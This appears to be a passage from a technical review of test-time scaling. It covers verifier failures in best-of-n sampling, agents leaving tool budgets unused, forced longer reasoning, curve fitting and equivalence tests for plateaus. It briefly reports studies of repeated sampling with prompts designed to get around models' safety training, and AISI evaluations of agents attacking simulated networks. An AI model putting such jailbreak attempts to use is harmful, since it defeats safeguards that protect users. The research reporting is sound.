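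Yano and colleagues also turned their formula into a stopping rule. The program fits two normal curves to the scores so far and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents the right answers. If the other curve is wider, the program stops once the number of draws passes the estimated n*, because it predicts that more draws will do harm. With a limit of 8,192 draws, this rule saved 21 to 32 per cent of the draws for the four reward models in the table and changed overall accuracy by less than a point.

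### Whether quality turns down, and where

Gui and colleagues look directly at the top of the score distribution, without assuming that it has any particular shape. They rank all the answers to a prompt by score and let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The expected quality of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> Q(u) · n·u<sup>n−1</sup> du

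The factor n·u<sup>n−1</sup> is the probability density of the highest rank among n random draws. As n grows, this density quickly concentrates near the top. At n = 64, nearly half of the selected answers come from the top 1 per cent of scores.

It follows that the curve of quality against n cannot have more turning points than Q. If quality falls as n grows, answers with higher scores must be worse on average somewhere in the ranking. It also follows that a fault confined to the top share δ of scores has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. If a reward model is wrong only about its top 0.1 per cent of answers, the fault will hardly show in an experiment with 50 samples but will show in one with 1,000. Quality that rises throughout an experiment may therefore stop rising with more samples than were tested.

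To see how often Q turns down in practice, Gui and colleagues first used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and in MATH-500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems. Four reward models scored the answers. When these models were given both question and answer, accuracy never fell by a statistically significant amount. When one of them, Tulu-3 8B, was given only the answers to MATH-500, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by 6 points at n = 256. The altered format, rather than the missing question, may have caused this, because the significant drop disappeared when the experimenters masked the question but kept the usual conversation format.

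They also examined public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. All six were on MBPP+, the Python programming problems that Stroebl and colleagues used. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two samples and was 5.9 points lower at 32. With Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B, best-of-32 was about 17 points less accurate than a single random answer. Even Nemotron-340B, a very large reward model, lost 7.6 points.

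Gui and colleagues found that declines were rare, while Yano and colleagues found the conditions for a decline in most of their cases. These findings are compatible. Gui and colleagues averaged over the prompts in each task and used at most 256 real answers per prompt, so they would miss declines that affect only some prompts or begin after more answers. Yano and colleagues' conditions describe what should happen with unlimited draws, and they apply only if the scores are normally distributed.

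Gui and colleagues then used half of the public data to find combinations with a bad top end and choose a limit on n for them, and tested the limit on the other half. On the six bad combinations, the limit improved accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32. A simpler measure, how often the reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one, was about as good at predicting where a limit would help. An experimenter with only that measure can still identify most of the risky cases, but not the n at which the problem starts.

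### Finding the cause of a plateau

To find out whether the verifier caused a plateau, the experimenter should use the same samples to plot three quantities against n: the verifier's score for the answer it selects, the true quality of that answer, and the true quality of the best answer in the sample. The third is the quality a program would get if it selected by ground truth.

| Verifier's score | True quality of its choice | Best true quality in the sample | Likely cause |
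|---|---|---|---|
| climbs | flat or falling | climbs | the verifier prefers wrong or mediocre answers |
| flat | flat | climbs | the verifier cannot tell good answers from better ones |
| climbs | flat | flat | the model produces nothing better, and the verifier's score rises on errors |
| flat | flat | flat | the samples are too alike, or all are already as good as possible or equally bad |

If the verifier's score keeps rising while true quality stays flat, there is reason to suspect the verifier, but only selecting answers by ground truth can confirm that it caused the plateau. If that selection removes the plateau, better answers were available and the verifier failed to pick them, as in Brown and colleagues' mathematics results. A pass-or-fail verifier usually produces the pattern in the second row, since its score cannot rise once an answer passes.

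The ground truth must be independent of the verifier. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the gap if they had used the original HumanEval tests both to select programs and to grade them, because every program that passed would have counted as correct.

A second check is to improve the verifier while changing nothing else. If the plateau rises, the verifier caused at least part of it. In the pass-or-fail example, suppose the experimenter adds another set of tests that also passes 5 per cent of wrong answers, independently of the first set. Only 0.25 per cent of wrong answers now pass both sets, and the limit rises from 69 to 98 per cent. The rise will be smaller if both sets miss the same errors.

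If the search ended with some of its budget left, early stopping may also have contributed. To check, the experimenter can draw the remaining samples and use the verifier to choose again from the full set. If the new choice is better by ground truth than the answer the chooser accepted, stopping early reduced quality. If only selection by ground truth finds a better answer, the verifier would have limited the result even after a full search. This is true of the pass-or-fail program, which stops after about seven draws on average when the limit is 100. Drawing the other 93 and choosing at random among the answers that pass would leave its accuracy at 69 per cent.

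## Giving a model more thinking time or a larger tool budget

When a program stops sampling early, the experimenter can draw the remaining samples and see what it missed, but a model that is reasoning through a problem or searching the web has to do the extra work itself. The experimenter can offer it a larger budget, show it how much is left, or make it continue after it has answered. Comparing the results helps explain why the model stopped.

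### Three conditions

Suppose an agent may make up to 100 searches before it answers a question. The experimenter runs it in three ways:

- With free stopping, the agent may answer at any point up to the cap.
- With a displayed budget, the cap is the same, but after every search the agent sees how many it has left.
- With forced continuation, the program records the agent's first answer and then makes it keep searching.

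The instructions should tell the model that it gains nothing by leaving searches unused. Otherwise a maximiser that is trying to save searches could look like a satisficer in all three conditions.

| Chooser | Free stopping | Displayed budget | Forced continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser that knows the cap | uses nearly all of it | no change | has little budget left to use |
| Maximiser that underestimates the cap | may stop early | searches more and improves | improves |
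| Satisficer with a fixed threshold | stops early | no change | improves |
| Chooser that is stuck | stops early | no change | does not improve |

A maximiser that underestimates the cap may stop early to make sure it answers before the program cuts it off. The last column assumes that a chooser keeps its best answer so far.

For example, if the satisficer has a threshold of 0.8 and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it makes a k-th search only when the first k − 1 found nothing acceptable, which has probability 0.8<sup>k−1</sup>. Adding these probabilities up to a cap of B gives the average number of searches, (1 − 0.8<sup>B</sup>)/0.2. With caps of 5, 10, 20 and 100, it makes 3.4, 4.5, 4.9 and 5.0 searches on average. If the program forces ten more searches after the first acceptable option, the average value of the best option found rises from 0.90 to 0.94.

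The experimenter should plot quality against both the budget offered and the budget used. If quality levels off while the budget used keeps rising, the extra searching is not helping. If the budget used levels off too, the chooser is not searching more, so the plateau does not show what more searching would achieve.

### An agent that left most of its budget unused

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, came close to running all three conditions. Their agents had one tool for web searches and another for opening pages, each with its own cap. The main benchmark, BrowseComp, has 1,266 questions that take persistent searching to answer. The plain agent did not know how much budget it had left. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

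| Agent | Cap per tool | Accuracy | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| Plain | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| Plain | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| Budget displayed | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

Raising the search cap tenfold increased the plain agent's searches by only 80 per cent, and almost all of the increase came between caps of 10 and 30. When the cap was 50, the agent reached it on only 0.8 per cent of questions, so it was ending nearly every run itself.

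An agent with a constant 7 per cent chance of stopping after each search would average 7.4, 12.7 and 14.3 searches at the three caps, close to the plain agent's averages. A satisficer behaves this way if every search is equally likely to produce an acceptable answer. An agent that gives up at random does too, so the number of searches is not enough to tell why an agent stopped.

Accuracy did not rise in proportion to the number of searches. When the cap rose from 10 to 30, the agent searched 75 per cent more and its accuracy rose by 0.2 points. When the cap rose from 30 to 100, it made only half a search more on average, but its accuracy rose by 2.1 points. Only 9.2 per cent of questions had reached the cap of 30, so nearly a quarter of those would have had to change from wrong to right to produce the whole gain. That is possible, but the accuracy at 100 has a margin of 1.2 points over three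 runs, so chance may explain much of the gain.

On other tasks, agents used different shares of the budget they were offered. On 114 customer-service tasks, a plain agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same results with caps of 30 and 50 calls, because it used only 6.6 on average. On 500 software-repair tasks, an agent using Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.8 per cent with a cap of 50 calls and 63.0 per cent with a cap of 70. It averaged 46.0 and 53.6 calls respectively, so the lower cap probably stopped many runs before the agent had finished. Such an improvement is no evidence that the agent would keep looking for a better solution after finding an adequate one.

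### What displaying the budget changed

With a cap of 10, showing the agent its budget raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 10.3 to 12.8 per cent. That matched the accuracy of the agent with a cap of 100 and no budget display, at about two-thirds of the cost. With a cap of 100, showing the budget raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three search benchmarks.

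At the cap of 10, the agent made only slightly more searches when it could see its budget, but it opened nearly twice as many pages. The gain therefore seems to have come mostly from searching differently, which the simple predictions above do not cover. On the software tasks, showing the budget raised the success rate at a cap of 50 from 36.8 to 55.4 per cent, with almost no change in the number of calls. Knowing the cap may have helped the agent finish within it.

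However, Liu and colleagues also gave the agent advice with the display. They advised it to run three to five varied searches at once and open up to two or three pages when at least 70 per cent of the budget remained, and to run a single focused search when less than 30 per cent remained. This advice could improve results even for an agent that already knew its budget. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could give one group of agents only the advice and another group only the running count.

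An agent may also treat a displayed budget as an instruction to use all of it. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) guards against this in one condition, where the prompt states a reasoning budget but says the model does not have to use it all.

### Satisfied or stuck

Liu and colleagues explain that the plain agent, unaware that it had budget left, stopped either because it thought its answer was sufficient or because it was stuck. Either reason can produce a plateau in accuracy and in budget used, but they have to be separated because only the first involves a threshold. An agent that stops at a sufficient answer might find a better one if it continued, whereas a stuck agent would gain nothing from a larger budget unless it found a new approach.

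Maximising and satisficing are harder to tell apart on BrowseComp because its answers are either right or wrong, so a maximiser that is sure of its answer should also stop. The plain agent was right only 12.6 per cent of the time. If it usually stopped because it was content with its answer, it was usually overconfident, but this does not show that it would knowingly accept less than the best.

The agent's final message gives a first indication of why it stopped. The prompt that displayed the budget told the agent to write "None" if it could not find the answer. An experimenter could count the runs that ended in "None" separately from those that ended with a definite answer, before using more direct tests of whether the agent was stuck.

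### What forced continuation found

In the forced-continuation runs, the program replied to each proposed answer with a message telling the agent to use more tools. It let the agent finish only after the agent had refused five times in a row. Accuracy improved at first and then levelled off. When the agent could also see its budget, accuracy kept improving beyond that level.

The improvement means that the plain agent had stopped on some questions it could have answered. It does not show that the agent was satisfied with its first answers, because the message also said that budget remained and suggested looking at different sources. An agent that was stuck might have needed only that suggestion. A neutral message such as "continue" would make the result easier to interpret. The later plateau is also ambiguous, since an agent may refuse to go on because it is confident or because it has run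 out of ideas.

Liu and colleagues also built a program called BATS, in which the model checks each proposed answer against the requirements in the question. They compared a version that stopped at the first answer to pass this check with one that made new attempts until the budget ran out and then had a judge model choose among the answers that had passed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a cap of 100 calls per tool, accuracy was:

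| Benchmark | Stops at the first answer that passes | Continues until the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 18.7% | 24.6% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese web searches) | 39.1% | 46.0% |
| HLE-Search (expert questions that need searches) | 23.0% | 27.0% |

The two versions behave identically until an answer passes, so, apart from chance, the gain must come from questions where the model passed a wrong answer and later found the right one. Stopping early reduced accuracy because the check made mistakes. Continuing cost about $1.10 per BrowseComp question, compared with 10 cents for the plain agent.

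Even the version that stops early can keep improving as its budget grows. On BrowseComp-ZH, the accuracy of its first verified answer rose from 29.8 per cent with a cap of 3 to 37.4 per cent with a cap of 200, while the plain agent levelled off at 30.7 per cent. When some requirements remain unchecked, BATS keeps searching only if it has enough budget left, so it searches longer when the cap is higher. The students whose thresholds rose with menu size produced a similar curve.

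### Forcing a model to think for longer

Experimenters often measure a model's thinking time in reasoning tokens and limit those tokens as they would limit a person's time. But a model may not keep to a limit stated in its prompt. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that their model stayed within a stated token limit in only two of five test runs. They therefore used a method called budget forcing, in which a program controls the length of the reasoning directly. The program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning to shorten it, or blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait" to lengthen it.

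Budget forcing raised accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 50 to 57 per cent, or from 15 problems to 17. The gains had levelled off by the sixth forced continuation, and too many continuations could send the model into repetitive loops. The wording of the prompt to continue may also have mattered. After two continuations, the model solved one more problem with "Wait" but no more with "Hmm" or "Alternatively", though a difference of one problem could easily be chance.

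Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that most of the rise in such curves comes from cutting the reasoning short. If a model needs 4,000 tokens to solve a problem, a cap of 500 makes it answer before it has finished reasoning. Accuracy then rises with the cap until the cap exceeds the length the model would use without one. Wu found this pattern in all four models tested with caps. Satisficers and maximisers would both show this pattern, so only the part of the curve beyond the model's natural length can reveal its stopping rule.

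Beyond that length, Wu found little improvement. One reasoning model scored 77.8 per cent on the AIME problems both before and after two added "Waits", and kept the same answer 99 per cent of the time after the first. A weaker model, Qwen2.5-72B, changed its answer 30 per cent of the time after the first "Wait" and improved from 15.6 to 18.9 per cent after the second. The s1 model sometimes switched back and forth between answers. On one pair of problems, it solved only one after the first "Wait" and only the other after the second.

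Forcing a model to reason for longer can reduce its accuracy. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, used the same method on three small reasoning models. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 per cent as the average reasoning length increased from 385 to 1,100 tokens, but fell to 70.3 per cent at 15,980 tokens. They suggest that repeated "Waits" make the answers more varied, and that some variety helps a model move off a wrong answer but too much also moves it off right ones.

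A chooser that could go back to its best earlier answer would not lose accuracy in this way. The experimenter should record the model's answer at every forced continuation, then ask the model at the end to choose among them. If the right answer is on the list and the model picks another, it has trouble recognising good answers. If the last answer is worse than the one the model picks from the list, forcing it to continue without letting it go back hid some of its ability.

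### Tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one, the model reads irrelevant statements about probability and then has to count two items, such as an apple and an orange, so the answer is always 2. When Claude Opus 4 was prompted to reason more, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90. When irrelevant Python code replaced the probability statements, it fell to about 80 per cent. OpenAI's o3 was much less affected by the probability statements. The models tested showed no such decline on standard arithmetic problems.

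In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. A few worked examples largely corrected this.

A model loses nothing by stopping early on tasks where extra reasoning doesn't improve its answers. Even if tokens were free, a maximiser would leave budget unused if it could predict that more reasoning would make its answer worse. Experimenters therefore need to know whether extra reasoning helps on a task before treating unused budget as evidence of satisficing.

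Results can also depend on how the experimenter varies reasoning length. Gema and colleagues requested different lengths in some runs and let the model choose its own length in others. In the second kind of run, they drew five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. On the counting questions with five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent for the shortest answers to 30 per cent for the longest, but it did not fall in this way when the prompt requested more reasoning. A model that starts badly may both write more and get the answer wrong, so comparing natural lengths does not show that the extra reasoning caused the mistake. Muennighoff and colleagues saw a similar pattern and suggested that the short answers were often on the right track from the start.

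Experiments that request a length give better evidence of cause, but the models followed the requests only loosely. Gema and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against the number of tokens the models actually used, grouped by requested budget.

### Do models reason more when it is worth more?

A resource-rational chooser weighs the expected benefit of further thought against the resources it would use. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tested whether language models behave this way without training that rewards them for saving computation. Each problem listed 3 to 16 variables and the results of several trials, and the model had to find the two variables that determined the outcome.

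DeepSeek R1 wrote more as the number of variables and trials grew, and it wrote the most for "exclusive or" rules, which are harder to work out. With more variables, the models also tended to switch from testing pairs one at a time to eliminating every pair that a trial contradicted. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges from letting models reason for longer.

Their evidence does not establish this, because the experiment never varied the cost of reasoning. The number of possible pairs rises from 3 with three variables to 120 with sixteen, so almost any method of finding the right pair takes longer with more variables. Even a satisficer that stops at the first pair that fits would write more. Hu and colleagues themselves say longer reasoning may reflect the models' difficulty keeping track of intermediate results. A better test would keep the problem the same and vary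 a charge per thousand tokens, like the charge for opening a listing.

### Evidence from very large budgets

The declines and plateaus above come mostly from small models or from tasks chosen to expose a weakness. Evaluations of agents on long tasks have found continued gains at much larger budgets. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent. About 8 per cent of its cybersecurity tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. Newer models gained more from larger budgets, according to The Decoder's report on the study, *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*.

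AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that gains continued on two simulated networks that agents had to attack in many steps. Performance improved by up to 59 per cent between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau. In another set of tests, AISI imposed a cap of 2.5 million tokens and warned that this made the models look less capable than they were, so a plateau at such a cap would be caused by the cap itself.

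*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds plateaus in models from every release period it examines. AISI cautions that the plateaus it found might move with larger samples. Telling a true ceiling from slow gains requires fitting the curves.

These gains are only weak evidence that the models maximise. A cybersecurity task often has a definite goal, such as finding a hidden piece of text, and a satisficer whose threshold is that goal would also keep working until it got there. AISI also counts a task as solved from the moment the model succeeds, so its curves cannot fall as Ghosal and colleagues' did.

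Unsolved mathematics also has definite goals. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 open problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs, so a plausible but invalid argument does not count. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3 per cent) with a budget of $300 per problem. Each system had one attempt per problem and up to 72 hours.

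Epoch AI has since listed 17 of the problems as solved, but its list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI. The difference between 2 and 17 therefore does not measure the benefit of a larger budget.

### Longer attempts and more attempts

An experimenter can use a larger budget for a longer attempt or for more attempts, and the two test different things. For a related set of open problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes four runs per problem, each with up to a million output tokens. One run with up to four million tokens would have the same total budget but could give very different results.

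Suppose a model usually stops after 200,000 tokens and has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem. Raising its limit from one million tokens to four million changes nothing, because it already stops well short of the limit. Four independent attempts raise its chance of at least one success to 34 per cent. Its success rate plotted against total tokens would therefore rise, even though the model stops just as early in every attempt. If a problem takes two million tokens of continuous work, four runs limited to one million tokens each will all fail, while a single run with a limit of four million might succeed.

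## Telling a true ceiling from slow logarithmic gains

When results look flat at a large budget, the curve may have reached a ceiling, or it may still be rising too slowly to notice. Distinguishing the two requires a wide range of budgets, many tasks and a careful choice of which curve to fit.

### Three candidate curves

Let n be the number of samples, options or other units of budget. Three formulas cover most of the curves an experimenter will meet:

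- **Logarithmic:** a + b·log<sub>2</sub> n. Every doubling of n adds b, and there is no ceiling.
- **Power-law approach to a ceiling:** c − d·n<sup>−e</sup>. Every doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining gap below the ceiling c.
- **Exponential approach to a ceiling:** c − d·r<sup>n</sup>, with r between 0 and 1. Every single extra unit removes the same fraction of the gap, so the gap closes much faster.

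In the formulas for menu size, a maximiser's expected best grows logarithmically with the number of options, n, if values are exponentially distributed. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, it falls short of the top by 1/(n + 1), a power-law approach. A satisficer approaches its plateau exponentially, with a shortfall that shrinks roughly as q<sup>n</sup>, where q is the chance that an option is unacceptable. *Parcae* (2026) also reports an exponential approach, for language models that run text through the same layers repeatedly. Extra loops at test time brought little gain beyond about the number used in training.

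Suppose three systems have these accuracies, in percentage points:

- Curve A: 40 + 2·log<sub>2</sub> n
- Curve B: 60 − 20·n<sup>−0.15</sup>
- Curve C: 50 − 10·0.9<sup>n</sup>

| n | A (logarithmic) | B (power law) | C (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 41.0 |
| 4 | 44.0 | 43.8 | 43.4 |
| 16 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 48.1 |
| 64 | 52.0 | 49.3 | 50.0 |
| 256 | 56.0 | 51.3 | 50.0 |
| 1,024 | 60.0 | 52.9 | 50.0 |

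At n = 4 the three curves are within 0.6 points of each other. By n = 64, C has practically stopped rising, but A and B are still hard to tell apart. B's first doubling adds 1.98 points, almost as much as A's, and each later doubling adds about 10 per cent less than the one before.

B has a ceiling of 60, but at n = 1,024 it is still 7 points below that ceiling, and it would need about 470 million samples to come within 1 point. A curve can therefore have a true ceiling that no practical experiment would reach.

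### Why a logarithmic curve looks flat

Curve A gains 2 points from one extra sample when n goes from 1 to 2. It also gains 2 points when n goes from 512 to 1,024, but that takes 512 extra samples, so each adds only about 0.004 points on average. On a linear axis that runs to 1,024, A makes half of its 20-point rise in the first 3 per cent of the width and only 2 points of it in the right-hand half, so most readers would call it a plateau. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width, A is a straight line, B bends gently and C levels off sharply.

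A percentage cannot follow curve A for ever. A would reach 100 after 30 doublings, at about a billion samples, so the real curve would have to bend before then. (The dollar value of the best option on a menu has no such limit, and could keep growing logarithmically.)

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits bounded measures such as pass rates with an S-shaped curve. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the curve rises slowly at first, steepens and then approaches a ceiling. It gave more stable fits than a power law. The data came from training runs, but the shape is also relevant to test-time budgets. The middle of the curve is nearly straight, so an experiment that covers only the middle will find logarithmic gains even though there is a ceiling at larger budgets.

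### Whether the data can tell them apart

An accuracy near 50 per cent measured on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Curves A and B differ by 2.7 points at n = 64, which is too little to tell them apart, and by 7.1 points at n = 1,024, which looks like more than enough.

The problem is harder in practice because the experimenter does not know the slope of the logarithmic curve and has to fit it. Suppose B is the true curve and the experimenter measures it without error at n = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The best logarithmic fit is 40.4 + 1.54·log<sub>2</sub> n, which is within 0.4 points of B at all these sizes and explains 99 per cent of the variation. At n = 1,024 the fit predicts 55.8, but the true value is 52.9. The experimenter therefore has to detect a difference of 2.9 points at that size, not 7.1, and 500 tasks are too few to do this reliably. Six more doublings,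 to n = 65,536, would widen the difference to 8.9 points.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran into this problem with two reinforcement-learning runs. They fitted a logarithmic curve and an S-shaped curve to results from the first 200 training steps. Both curves explained more than 99 per cent of the variation on average and were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, bringing total compute to nearly twice that of the first 200 steps. One run stayed closer to the logarithmic forecast, and the other levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. They could not have predicted this difference from how well the curves fitted the early results.

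A curve can also fit better because its formula is more flexible. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) measures how many steps ahead models learn to look as training continues, and fits the results with both a power law, which has no ceiling, and an exponential approach to a ceiling. The curve with a ceiling fitted better in every case. However, it can imitate the fitted power laws almost perfectly if its ceiling is very high, so it could hardly have fitted worse, and only the size of its advantage is evidence for a ceiling. A safer test is to fit both curves to results from the smaller budgets only, then compare their forecasts with results at the largest budgets.

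Using the same tasks at every budget also makes small gains easier to detect. The difference between two accuracies of about 50 per cent has a standard error of 3.2 points if each is measured on a separate set of 500 tasks. If both are measured on the same 500, only tasks whose result changes between budgets add to the error. When the result changes on 8 per cent of the 500 tasks, the standard error is about 1.3 points.

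The experimenter has to measure how many individual results change, because many can change even when the net difference is small. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their accuracies differed by only 0.58 points, but on 17.7 per cent of the problems only one of them was right.

### Testing for a plateau

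Suppose accuracy rises by 2 points when the budget doubles, with a standard error of 1.3. The gain is not statistically significant, but this is exactly what we would expect from curve A, which never levels off. A non-significant gain means the data are compatible with no gain, but they may be equally compatible with a gain large enough to matter.

Statistical procedures can show that a gain is too small to matter, but none can confirm that it is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains. The experimenter first has to decide the smallest gain that would matter. In trials of treatments for lower back pain, for example, researchers use 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, the difference at which patients say they feel slightly better. For a language model, a user might decide that a gain of less than 1 point of accuracy is not worth the cost of doubling the compute.

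The experimenter then tests whether the true gain is below that limit. Suppose they run the same 500 tasks at n = 64 and n = 1,024, four doublings apart. At the larger budget, 32 tasks change from wrong to right and 28 from right to wrong.

1. The net gain is 4 tasks, or 0.8 points.
2. Results changed on 12 per cent of tasks, so the standard error is √(0.12/500), or 1.55 points.
3. The one-sided 95 per cent upper limit on the gain is 0.8 + 1.645 × 1.55 = 3.35 points.
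4. Spread over four doublings, this is 0.84 points per doubling, which is below the limit of 1.

The experimenter can therefore reject an average gain of 1 point or more per doubling. If the same counts had come from a single doubling, the upper limit would have been 3.35 points, and the result would have been inconclusive. Testing a wide range of budgets thus makes it much easier to rule out small gains per doubling. The limit on the average also applies to the last doubling if gains shrink as the budget grows, but not if the curve steepens later, as an S-shaped curve does.

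A falling curve would pass this test too. To show that results are flat, the experimenter also has to rule out a loss of 1 point or more per doubling. Together, these two one-sided tests form the usual equivalence test. At the 5 per cent level, the results pass when the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between the two limits. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) points out that the familiar 95 per cent interval is the wrong one for this test. In the example, the 90 per cent interval runs from −0.44 to 0.84 points per doubling, so the results pass.

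#### How many tasks the test needs

Singh gives a formula for the number of tasks:

N = s × (2.49/m)²

Here s is the share of tasks whose result changes and m is the largest gain that would not matter, both as proportions. If the true gain is zero, a one-sided test then has an 80 per cent chance of success. (Singh presents the formula for the two-sided version, but both tests then have to succeed, which happens only about 60 per cent of the time. Replacing 2.49 with 2.93 restores the 80 per cent.)

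The formula gives 464 tasks when 12 per cent of results change and the limit is 4 points over four doublings. It gives about 4,950 tasks when 8 per cent of results change and the limit is 1 point over a single doubling. If the true gain is half the limit instead of zero, the test needs four times as many tasks.

#### Choosing the limit in advance

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting the limits before collecting data, because an experimenter who chooses them afterwards can always find some that the results satisfy. Researchers who claim that a compressed model is as good as the original rarely do this. Singh examined 16 such claims and found none that stated a numerical limit in advance.

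Alternatively, one can report the tightest limit the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the example, this limit is 0.84 points per doubling, and readers can decide whether that is small. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses such limits only to state which effects the data exclude, not to prove equivalence. It also warns that effects too small for its tests to exclude could accumulate over repeated runs of a process.

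The warning applies to budgets as well. Between n = 64 and n = 1,024, curve B gains 0.91 points per doubling, so with enough tasks it would pass the test for a plateau with a limit of 1 point. Yet it later gains another 7 points. Passing the test shows that the next doubling is probably not worthwhile, but not that the system has reached its ceiling.

### How a mixture of problems produces a power law

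With repeated sampling, the shape of the curve depends heavily on the mix of problems. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so pass@k, the chance of at least one success, approaches 1 exponentially. But Brown and colleagues found that the average over a benchmark often improves much more slowly, as a power law.

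Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. Suppose a benchmark's problems have success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> dp = 1/(k + 1)

After 10 attempts, 9.1 per cent of the problems remain unsolved, and after 100 attempts, 1.0 per cent. If every problem had p = 0.5 instead, only 0.1 per cent would remain after 10 attempts. The slow decline comes from the hardest problems. After k attempts, most unsolved problems have a success probability below about 1/k, and the share of all problems below that threshold falls only in proportion to 1/k.

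More generally, if the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to p<sup>b−1</sup>, the average failure rate eventually falls as k<sup>−b</sup>. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, its converse. (They use the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is nearly the same as the failure rate when failures are rare.) They tested 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts meant to get around models' safety training. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem or prompt, and the average usually followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B on the attack prompts, where average failures fell faster than any power law because every prompt succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of very hard prompts slowed the decline.

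The exponent b depends on the model as well as the benchmark. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analyses a simplified linear model in which some cases are inherently noisier than others. In this model, b rises with more training data until it reaches a limit set by the hardest cases. Two models can therefore improve at different rates on the same benchmark even if they stop searching at the same point.

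Averaging over different types of menu can also make a satisficer look like a maximiser. If the share of acceptable options varies evenly between 0 and 1 across menu types, the satisficer's average chance of finding nothing acceptable among n options is 1/(n + 1). Its average result then approaches its plateau as slowly as a maximiser's approaches the highest possible value when option values are uniformly distributed. An experimenter who uses the shape of the curve as evidence should therefore fit a separate curve for each type of menu, or use only menus with the same share of acceptable options.

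### Forecasting pass@k from fewer attempts

Drawing thousands of attempts per problem is expensive, so researchers often fit a curve to a few attempts and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, examine the commonest method, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k. They identify four faults:

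- The points on the line are not independent, because every estimate of pass@k comes from the same attempts.
- Some points are much noisier than others, but the fit gives them equal weight.
- The data may not follow a power law at all.
- If they do, they may follow it only at values of k larger than those measured.

The last fault can cause large errors. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.6/k + 0.05/k<sup>0.1</sup>. The first term dominates at small k and the second at large k. A straight line through the failure rates at k = 1 and k = 10 on logarithmic axes predicts that 0.2 per cent of problems will remain unsolved at k = 1,000. The true figure is 2.6 per cent, eleven times as high.

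In Kazdan and colleagues' tests, straight-line forecasts often exceeded 100 per cent because they modelled the pass rate itself as a power of k. Brown and colleagues instead modelled the negative logarithm of the pass rate as a power of k. Forecasts from this form cannot exceed 100 per cent, but it shares the other weaknesses.

Kazdan and colleagues instead model how difficulty varies across problems by assuming that each problem's success probability, p, comes from a beta distribution, which has two parameters and covers values between 0 and 1. The number of successes on each problem then follows a beta-binomial distribution. They choose the parameters that make the observed counts most likely, then estimate pass@k by averaging 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> over the fitted distribution. A problem with no successes in ten attempts counts as evidence that p is small rather than zero. They also devote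 a larger share of attempts to problems with few successes, because these determine pass@k when k is large.

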